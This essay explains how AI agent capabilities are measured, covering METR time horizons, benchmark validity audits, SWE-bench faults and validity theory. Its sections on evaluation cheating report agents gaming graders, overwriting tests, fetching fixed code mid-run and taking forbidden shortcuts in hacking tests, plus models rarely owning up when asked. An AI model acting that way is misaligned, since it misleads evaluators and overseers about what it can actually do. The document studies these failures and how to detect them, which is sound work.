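A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in two hours. The experts METR hires are new to the task, much like a freelancer or a new employee in their first week. A programmer who already knows the software might need far less time. METR says its times therefore probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

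The horizon applies to software tasks like METR's. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score, and agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole.

A 50% success rate is also low for most purposes. METR reports 80% horizons too, but not 99% horizons. The curve in the example above gives a 99% horizon of 38 seconds. To check that figure, METR would need a great many tasks that take people less than a minute, and a few broken tasks among them could change the result greatly.

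### Horizons from 2025 to 2026

METR's original paper, from March 2025, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. It also found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though both figures soon changed.

| Published | Recent model | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | 7 months (since 2019) |
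| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.3 months (since 2023) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | 3.6 months |

At these doubling times, horizons grow about threefold, sevenfold and tenfold in a year. But the periods and the tasks differ, so the acceleration is less clear than it appears in the table.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision, shows how much time-horizon estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. For models released since 2023, the horizon's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones, although the two sets of models were mostly the same. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for older models and higher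 ones for newer models make the trend steeper, which shortens the doubling time. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so both calculations used the same horizons for those models.

The main reason for the revision was a shortage of long tasks. People had taken eight hours or less on most of the tasks behind the original horizons, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, lowering the upper end from 21 hours to 12. But METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the earlier 14, and used estimates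 for the rest.

Agents soon became too capable for even the longer tasks to measure well. In early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Finding the length at which an agent fails half the time requires many tasks on which it mostly fails, and METR had few left.

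A test in this condition is also sensitive to small decisions in the analysis. METR (2026) found in March that it had made a mistake with regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

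METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, and models remain weaker on work that needs judgment. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

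The new figures fit the old ones reasonably well. GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, which is nearly two doublings at the new rate. That would raise the starting estimate of 12 hours to about 46, close to a 40-hour working week. However, the starting estimate has an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so a wide range of results would have fitted.

Progress was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. By March, when she was working at METR, she expected more than 100 hours.

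### Is a longer task harder for an AI?

The scale works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty, mostly from which models solved it, and then looked at how difficulty changed with human time.

Overall, human time was a good predictor of difficulty. Longer tasks were harder for the models, and the relation was close to a straight line with time on a logarithmic scale. But the line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that took a person 25 minutes was on average hardly more difficult for the models than one that took three.

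This makes some jumps on METR's chart much easier than others. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both tenfold increases, so they look equally large on the chart. But the first jump took much less improvement, because a model that could handle 3-minute tasks was already close to handling 30-minute ones.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted two curves that allow for the flat stretch and compared them with a simple logistic fit. For each fit, they left out some families of tasks and then predicted how the models would do on them. Both curves predicted better than the logistic fit on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the flat stretch casts more doubt on some of the older points on the chart than on the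 recent ones.

Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate as tasks go from a day to a month of human work. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises, a modest improvement in models could greatly lengthen their time horizons, whereas a steep rise could stall horizons even while models kept getting better.

In a separate analysis in the same paper, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of which models are better at these tasks and by how much, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

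Human time also leaves much of the variation in a model's success unexplained. If it alone determined the chance of success, as in the logistic fit, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Some tasks must be much easier for a given model than others of the same length, and running the same task again adds less information than running a new one.

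Outside software, human time can be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where human time and AI success were only weakly correlated. This may be because a long video takes a long time to watch even if the question about it is easy. They also cite a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks that found human time to be a weak predictor of AI success.

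*The "Length" of "Horizons"* objects to using time horizons to measure agency at all. It argues that people are our only good example of capable agents, so a measure of agency should describe how people differ. But it is hard to say in what sense Isaac Newton or James Watt had a longer time horizon than their contemporaries. This is a good reason not to treat a horizon as a general measure of agency, and not to assume that an AI with a one-month horizon could do whatever a very capable person does in a month. The objection is weaker against the more modest practice of using human time to sort software tasks by difficulty, which requires only the correlation that Nguyen and Fithian found.

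### How accurate are the human times?

METR's fit treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, although that figure may come from one or two successful attempts or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in late November to see how much this matters.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. Including the uncertainty in the human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours could be between about 4 and 23 hours.

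METR's average includes only the people who finished a task, though somebody who gives up after five hours would presumably have needed more than five. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28–47%. But METR's experts may be slow because they are new to the software, and correcting for that would lower the horizons. We don't know which effect is larger.

Doubling times hold up well because they depend only on the slope of the trend on a logarithmic scale. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, which moves all the points up by the same distance and leaves the slope unchanged.

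An error in the human times changes the trend only if it varies with task length. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger experts, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. For example, the times for one-hour tasks might be right, while tasks recorded as 16 hours would take a typical expert 32. A model series that seemed to go from 1 hour to 16 in 28 months would then have doubled its horizon five times instead of four, and the doubling time would be 5.6 months instead of seven. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

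### How much the curve matters

METR describes each agent with only two numbers, a and b, so doing better on hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

For example, suppose a new version of the agent with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 succeeds more often on very long tasks. A flatter curve then fits best, say with a = 3.6 and b = 0.5. The predicted chance of success on a 16-hour task rises from 15% to 21%, and the 50% horizon rises from 128 minutes to 147. But the flatter curve is also lower for short tasks, so the 80% horizon falls from 26 minutes to about 22, even though the new version may be no worse at any task.

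One remedy is to use the same slope b for every agent, which METR tried in its March note. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures. It also makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent, so also reporting the 80% horizon adds no information about how agents differ.

The choice of curve has little effect on the finding that horizons have grown exponentially. A commenter on shash42's *how to game the metr plot* (2025) points out that many other curves fit the results about as well and produce the same trend. However, the choice of model strongly affects forecasts. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable models of progress to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted equally well and gave similar estimates of past progress,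 but their forecasts differed widely. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

In its own comparison, METR found that an exponential trend fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date). METR rejects curves that level off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. That is a fair reason not to use one, but growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first, so the data can't rule it out.

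*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that using the same success rate for tasks of every length understates progress, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. If experts finish only 40% of month-long projects, an agent that matches them will have a 50% horizon of less than a month. The paper proposes comparing agents with people at each task length instead. In its analysis, switching to a stronger group of human experts moved the estimated date at which AI reaches human level on long software tasks only from early to late 2026.

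Comparing agents with people seems right in principle, but expressing the result in minutes doesn't. The 444 billion minutes in the title are more than 800,000 years. When an agent and a person do about equally well, their curves run close together and can cross almost anywhere, so a tiny change in the data produces a very different horizon. Reporting the difference in success rates would make more sense, but it would require good data on how often people fail, which METR's completion times from successful attempts can't provide on their own.

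### The dispute over the graph

The best-known general critique is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer. It responds partly to the importance that others give the chart. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". People who share the chart often suggest that AI may soon replace a large part of the world's office workers.

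METR doesn't draw that conclusion. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, and that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work. The two sides therefore disagree less about how realistic the tasks are than the critique's title suggests.

METR and Witkin disagree more about the trend. METR answers doubts about its particular tasks by pointing to other benchmarks, where it found similar exponential growth, though the absolute time horizons differed. In a reply that Transformer published, Witkin says these benchmarks can't confirm the trend because they share the faults of METR's: many of the human times are guesses by people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of the benchmarks.

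Witkin is right that ten benchmarks with the same fault are not ten independent confirmations. But guessed times are the least worrying of the three faults for the trend, since they distort it only if the guesses become steadily more or less accurate as tasks get longer. Training is more serious because, if companies train models on tasks like METR's, horizons will grow faster than ability on other work, and reanalyzing METR's data won't reveal this. Researchers would have to test the same models on tasks that companies have had no reason to train for.

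METR has also argued that the trend is useful even if its horizons are badly wrong. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings. When horizons doubled every seven months, a forecast would be off by about two years, and at 3.6 months per doubling it would be off by about one. The argument holds if the error is the same at every task length and the trend continues, but Moss's result is a reason to be careful about assuming the latter.

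Measured horizons can also understate what agents can do on some kinds of work. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, projects that would take people weeks or months, far longer than the horizons measured in early 2026. The goals were unusually precise, and she thinks agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on such tasks. An agent's horizon on software tasks can therefore vary widely with how precisely the goal is specified.

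### Timing people for a week or more

Measuring time horizons properly becomes expensive once they reach a working week. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and METR wants to time four successful attempts at each task. If every attempt succeeds, a two-hour task costs $800 and a 40-hour task costs $16,000. If half the attempts at the 40-hour task fail after a full week's work, it costs $32,000. With that failure rate, a set of 30 week-long tasks would cost $960,000 and take 9,600 hours, about five years of one person's full-time work.

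People are also likely to fail more often, because they give up, get other jobs or misunderstand the goal. Speed matters too, because the leading agents' horizons double every 3.6 months. If METR took a little over seven months to design the tasks and time the experts, those horizons would have quadrupled by then.

Estimating how long a task takes people is much cheaper than timing them, and METR relied on estimates for 26 of its 31 longest tasks in January. But the most recent part of the trend depends on the longest tasks. If the estimates for these are too high by a larger factor than the times for shorter tasks, progress will look faster than it is. METR could check for this by timing people on a random sample of the long tasks and comparing their times with the estimates.

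Cotra doubts that human time will remain a meaningful scale at this length, even with perfect measurements. Nobody can usefully split a short debugging job among several people, but several people can build different parts of a month-long software project, such as an online shop, at the same time. Planning the work as separate pieces may even help them. If most month-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies of it managing the others.

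She expects this probably won't work completely. People on a project rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down, and dividing six months of work so neatly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. Her colleague has suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need. On that scale, a project that ten people can finish in a week counts as a week long, and a mathematical conjecture that takes a year however many people work on it counts as a year. This would better measure how much each step depends on the last, but timing whole teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

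## When passing the test is not doing the task

Success rates and time horizons depend on a grader deciding which attempts succeeded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a pass to be evidence of an ability. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has that ability. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task.

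KernelBench, a set of tasks on writing fast code for graphics chips, had a problem with task validity because an agent could produce the right output without skill in writing such code. The test's software left correct results in the chip's memory, and the agent could copy them instead of calculating them.

Outcome validity fails if a grader passes unfinished work. Suppose an agent has to make an online shop accept discount codes, but its program handles only percentage discounts. If the tests include no other kind, the program passes. Both conditions can also fail in the other direction, making scores too low. WebArena, a test of using websites, limited how often agents could load pages, which stopped some from finishing. A grader may also reject good work because it takes an unexpected form.

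### An audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned these two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on their experience, earlier reports of faults, and a review of 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won conference awards. The checklist covers, for example, whether an agent can access the answers, whether somebody has verified the tests, and whether a model judge's ratings match people's.

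They then applied it to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The ten are not a random sample, so the same proportions may not hold for other benchmarks.

The simplest case is τ-bench, whose grader compares the final database with the correct one. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct database is the one the agent started with. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, which was more than an agent based on GPT-4o scored. On the retail tasks, doing nothing scores only 6%. These baselines should be reported with any score on the benchmark, like the 25% that guessing earns on four-option questions.

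The table includes CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks that Zhu and colleagues repaired as a case study.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% for doing nothing |
| CVE-Bench | The grader accepted signs of an attack that had not worked | 32.5 points too high |
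| KernelBench | The tests varied too little | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked model judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (web browser tasks) | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

The first two effects are how much an agent could gain from the fault, so published scores were not necessarily too high by that much. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are better evidence of how wrong real scores have been, because the first comes from re-examining programs that agents had written and the second from one leading agent's results.

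### How grader errors change a score

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts, and the grader passes 95% of the good attempts and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 attempts, the grader passes 38 of the 40 good ones and 12 of the 60 bad ones, so the reported score is 50%. In general,

r = ts + (1 − t)f

where r is the reported score, t is the true success rate, s is the share of good attempts that pass and f is the share of bad attempts that pass. The grader in the example is right about 86 of the 100 attempts, yet nearly a quarter of the passes are wrong.

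The same grader underrates a stronger agent, reporting a score of 87.5% when 90% of the agent's attempts are good. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 80%, so the grader overrates agents below that rate and underrates those above it.

Anyone who knows s and f can recover the true rate:

t = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 40%. The correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests is the special case in which s is 1 and f is the chance of a lucky guess. But the error rates have to be right for the agent being tested, because an agent that writes code to suit the tests will get more bad work past the grader than one that doesn't.

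Error rates that are the same for every agent don't change the ranking. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had defects. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the agents stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.958). Small errors matter more when agents' scores are close. Zhu and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in which incorrect solutions could pass on only 5.2% of tasks, yet 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places were wrong.

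### How SWE-bench grades a repair

SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether an agent can repair software. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each starts with an issue (a bug report or feature request) that people have since resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code.

A program then runs two groups of tests that the agent can't see, and the patch has to pass all of them. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second group passes both before and after the fix, so it shows whether the patch has broken anything else. If the issue is that a calendar program rejects 29 February, the first group would enter that date and the second would check that ordinary dates still work.

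Some of the original SWE-bench tests rejected correct patches, and some issues were too vague. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) therefore presented a version with 500 problems, which OpenAI selected after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches to merge into it. In March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which patches were written by people and which by models.

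The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so their decisions were inconsistent. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and about half the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

METR's adjustment uses the formula for t with s = 0.68 and f = 0. It assumes that the maintainers rejected good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accepted a bad patch. If they recognised some of the human patches from years before, 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller than 24 points. If they accepted some bad patches, the real gap is larger.

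The gap also depends on what counts as doing the task. Some rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's style. A working patch in poor style is a success if the claim is that a model can fix bugs, but at best a partial success if the claim is that it can save maintainers work. METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review.

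METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller comparison with a starker result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches using a rubric that covered core function, the agent's own tests, documentation, formatting and other quality problems. None of the 15 was ready to merge.

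Only four of those patches had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do what the issue required. METR estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue, so a patch that passed could still save substantial work. Both projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

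### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

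In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details the issue didn't mention. One set of tests uses a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working patch fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the issue didn't ask for. One original fix dealt with three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent is given only one.

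About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If nobody could solve them from the issue alone, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had nearly reached it.

A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the issue didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled when the software's developers had introduced that setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the issues. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed some of them, OpenAI had another model check for this.

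OpenAI concludes that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect real progress in programming. This is a little too strong, because the evidence shows that the models had been trained on some of the problems but not how much this raised their scores. The evidence is still a good reason to ignore small differences between models that score close to the ceiling.

METR's maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't necessarily contradict the audit. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while the maintainers judged patches that the tests had rejected, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also be bad. The sample of 27 issues is also too small to rule out a much higher error rate.

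OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Yet the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the leading model must have passed about a third of the broken tasks. Some of these are too easy because their tests check only part of what the agent is supposed to build. Others may have leaked. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

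### Answers found during a run

An agent with tools may find the answer while it works, even if the problem is newer than its training data. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this solution contamination. They distinguish it from grader gaming, in which an agent satisfies the grader without doing the task. In late 2025, CAISI searched its records of past evaluations for both.

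On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to repair a piece of software but downloaded a later version that already contained the fix. Models found answers this way in at least 0.1% of runs on that benchmark and 0.3% on Cybench. They gamed the grader in at least 0.2% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, where some models knocked out the target computer without using the weakness the task was about.

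These rates include only successful cheating that CAISI detected. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. The rates also depend heavily on the model and what it can access, and were far higher in Liu and Han's early runs with web access. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites a test by the company Scale AI in which scores fell by about 15% once agents could no longer access a website that hosts many benchmarks.

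### Exploiting the grader

Researchers also call grader gaming "reward hacking." An agent may write code that works only for the cases in the tests, or switch off a check that its code would fail. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone, and vague instructions can leave it unclear what the rules forbid.

In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five leading models it studied took forbidden shortcuts in its hacking tests. The Decoder gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks much depends on how developers train a model.

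Other researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, made benchmark tasks impossible, so that a model could pass only by cheating. They found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two results are compatible, since exploiting a loophole can take skill, and a model that can't do the task honestly needs one to pass.

Asking a model about its own cheating is a weak check. When AISI did so afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

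*SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking by comparing an agent's results on two sets of tests. The agent gets a description of a program and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the features in combination. For example, one visible test might sort the rows of a spreadsheet and another might hide some rows, while a hidden test does both on the same spreadsheet. The leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

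The gap shows that passing the visible tests is poor evidence of a working program, especially a large one. It is less clear that the gap measures reward hacking, because features can interfere with each other in ways that an honest programmer overlooks, and larger programs have more features.

### How to count the runs that cheated

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails the other two. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 71% (five out of seven) if the three cheating runs are excluded.

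The choice can matter far more for time horizons. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold.

| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

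The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which equals more than 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR normally counts cheating as failure but does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure is right for measuring how often an agent does the job it was given. But it can understate capability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one. Excluding the runs with cheating doesn't solve this, since agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding those runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. It is best to close the loophole and run the task again.

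### Checking the grader

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding hidden tests because they make it harder to write code that fits only the known cases. But tests that the agent can't see may also require things it has no way of knowing, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Hidden tests also don't stop an agent from looking up the fix. CAISI now runs its programming evaluations offline, but on many other tasks, working offline would also cut the agent off from manuals that a person would use.

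Reviewing transcripts can catch both kinds of cheating. CAISI gives several models the record of a run, the grader's verdict and the intended solution. According to CAISI, each model rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports only results with an average rating of at least 5. People then check cases of successful cheating. Clearer rules for the agents also reduced false alarms. One old rule forbade looking up "any additional information" about a weakness, although CAISI didn't mind agents reading the software's source code.

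Reviewers can still miss cheating, and AISI warns that more capable models may hide it better. Reviewing only the runs that passed also creates a bias. Terminal-Bench requires the trajectories of all passing runs and scores any that exploited a loophole as zero. In the example with a true success rate of 40%, a perfect review of this kind would remove the 12 bad passes but not restore the two good attempts that the grader had failed, leaving a score of 38%.

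Experts with a rubric can judge things that tests don't cover, such as whether code is easy to maintain. But they are slow, and the maintainers' 68% shows that they can disagree about good work. Much of that disagreement was about finishing touches, since the maintainers judged the human patches to be, on average, 90% of the way to acceptable. So rating progress would lose less information than a yes-or-no verdict.

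A model judge is much cheaper but can make absurd mistakes. WebArena's accepted an empty reply on some tasks. Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench limits this risk by using its judge only for narrow questions that a program can't settle.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared two reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the tasks broken, while a panel of engineers found 249. The engineers saw low-coverage tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so the agents may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so the benchmark may contain more broken tasks than either group found.

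People can estimate any grader's errors by regrading a random sample of its passes and failures. Suppose a grader passes 50% of attempts, and people regrade 100 passes and 100 failures. If they find that 76 of the passes and 4 of the failures were good work, the corrected score is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 4%, or 40%, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. This assumes that the people are right, so at least two should grade each sampled attempt independently. The sample also has to come from the agent being tested, because a new agent may make different mistakes or find a new loophole.

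## From scores on tasks to a claim about an ability

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of logic puzzles, the grader makes no mistakes, and nobody has cheated. Concluding that the model can reason is still a large step, because we expect someone who reasons well to be good at other things too, such as finding the flaw in a contract. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what would justify this step. Freiesleben compares three influential theories and asks which best suits language models.

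### Three theories of validity

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawful relations to tasks and other constructs. On this view, before researchers write a reasoning test, they should list the tasks that involve reasoning, the abilities that should rise and fall with it, and those that shouldn't. Then they would test many models and check whether the scores fit the predicted network. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning scores should correlate with scores for working memory but not with scores for emotional intelligence. If they correlated equally with both, the 80% score would be weak evidence of reasoning.

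Samuel Messick and Michael Kane thought that people need to justify the conclusions they draw from a score and the ways they use it. A company that picks a model for tax forms because of its puzzle score is relying on an argument with several steps: the grading was right, the puzzles represent a wider class of problems, models that solve such problems also fill in tax forms well, and the consequences of relying on the score are acceptable. Researchers would need evidence for each step, and the same score could justify one use but not another.

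Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued in 2004 that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the mercury expand. To validate a reasoning benchmark by this standard, researchers would have to find whatever does the reasoning inside a model and show that changing it changes the score.

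### The case for the network

Freiesleben argues that when researchers report that a model can "reason", readers take the word in its human sense and assume that the model has related abilities too. A benchmark for reasoning therefore needs an account of what reasoning involves.

Freiesleben's next premise is that Borsboom's standard is too demanding for now. Researchers who study the insides of language models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but none that corresponds to reasoning as a whole. The argument-based view of Messick and Kane does not require such a mechanism, but Freiesleben objects that it does little to explain what reasoning is. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

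A network supplies that meaning without assuming that reasoning exists as a distinct thing inside the model. It is also easier to test on models than on people, because it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests. Freiesleben concludes that Cronbach and Meehl's theory is the best available for language models.

Borsboom's strongest objection is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". For example, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, but nobody would use shoe size as a reading test. Freiesleben replies that if reasoning does cause the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so checking for them is at least a necessary step. This is fair, and a failed check does count against the benchmark or the network. But a passed check doesn't rule out that something else, such as model size,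 produces the correlations.

A supporter of the argument-based view can object that a benchmark might fit its network perfectly and the company still wouldn't know whether to trust the model with tax forms. Freiesleben largely accepts this. He also wants researchers to check scores against the real outcome, and he expects the argument-based view to become more useful as attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. The two theories seem compatible, since one explains what "reasoning" means and the other explains what we may do with the score.

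Researchers also have to decide where the network should come from. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which a general factor explains why broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory correlate. But some studies suggest that language models can have high reasoning scores and very low working-memory scores, which conflicts with the theory. Either the tests are bad or the human network doesn't fit models, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark first. Kearns thinks importing a whole theory of human abilities distorts the theory, and would rather build up from models' own results. Doubting the benchmark is reasonable while so many benchmarks are poor, but if researchers always did so, no result could count against the network.

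### Item response theory

To check a network, researchers need estimates of ability that don't depend on which test a model happened to take. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question (or item) together. Its usual formula is the one given earlier for capabilities:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is steepness. In this example, an easy item has b = 0, a hard one has b = 2, and both have a = 1.

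| Ability θ | Success on the easy item | Success on the hard item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
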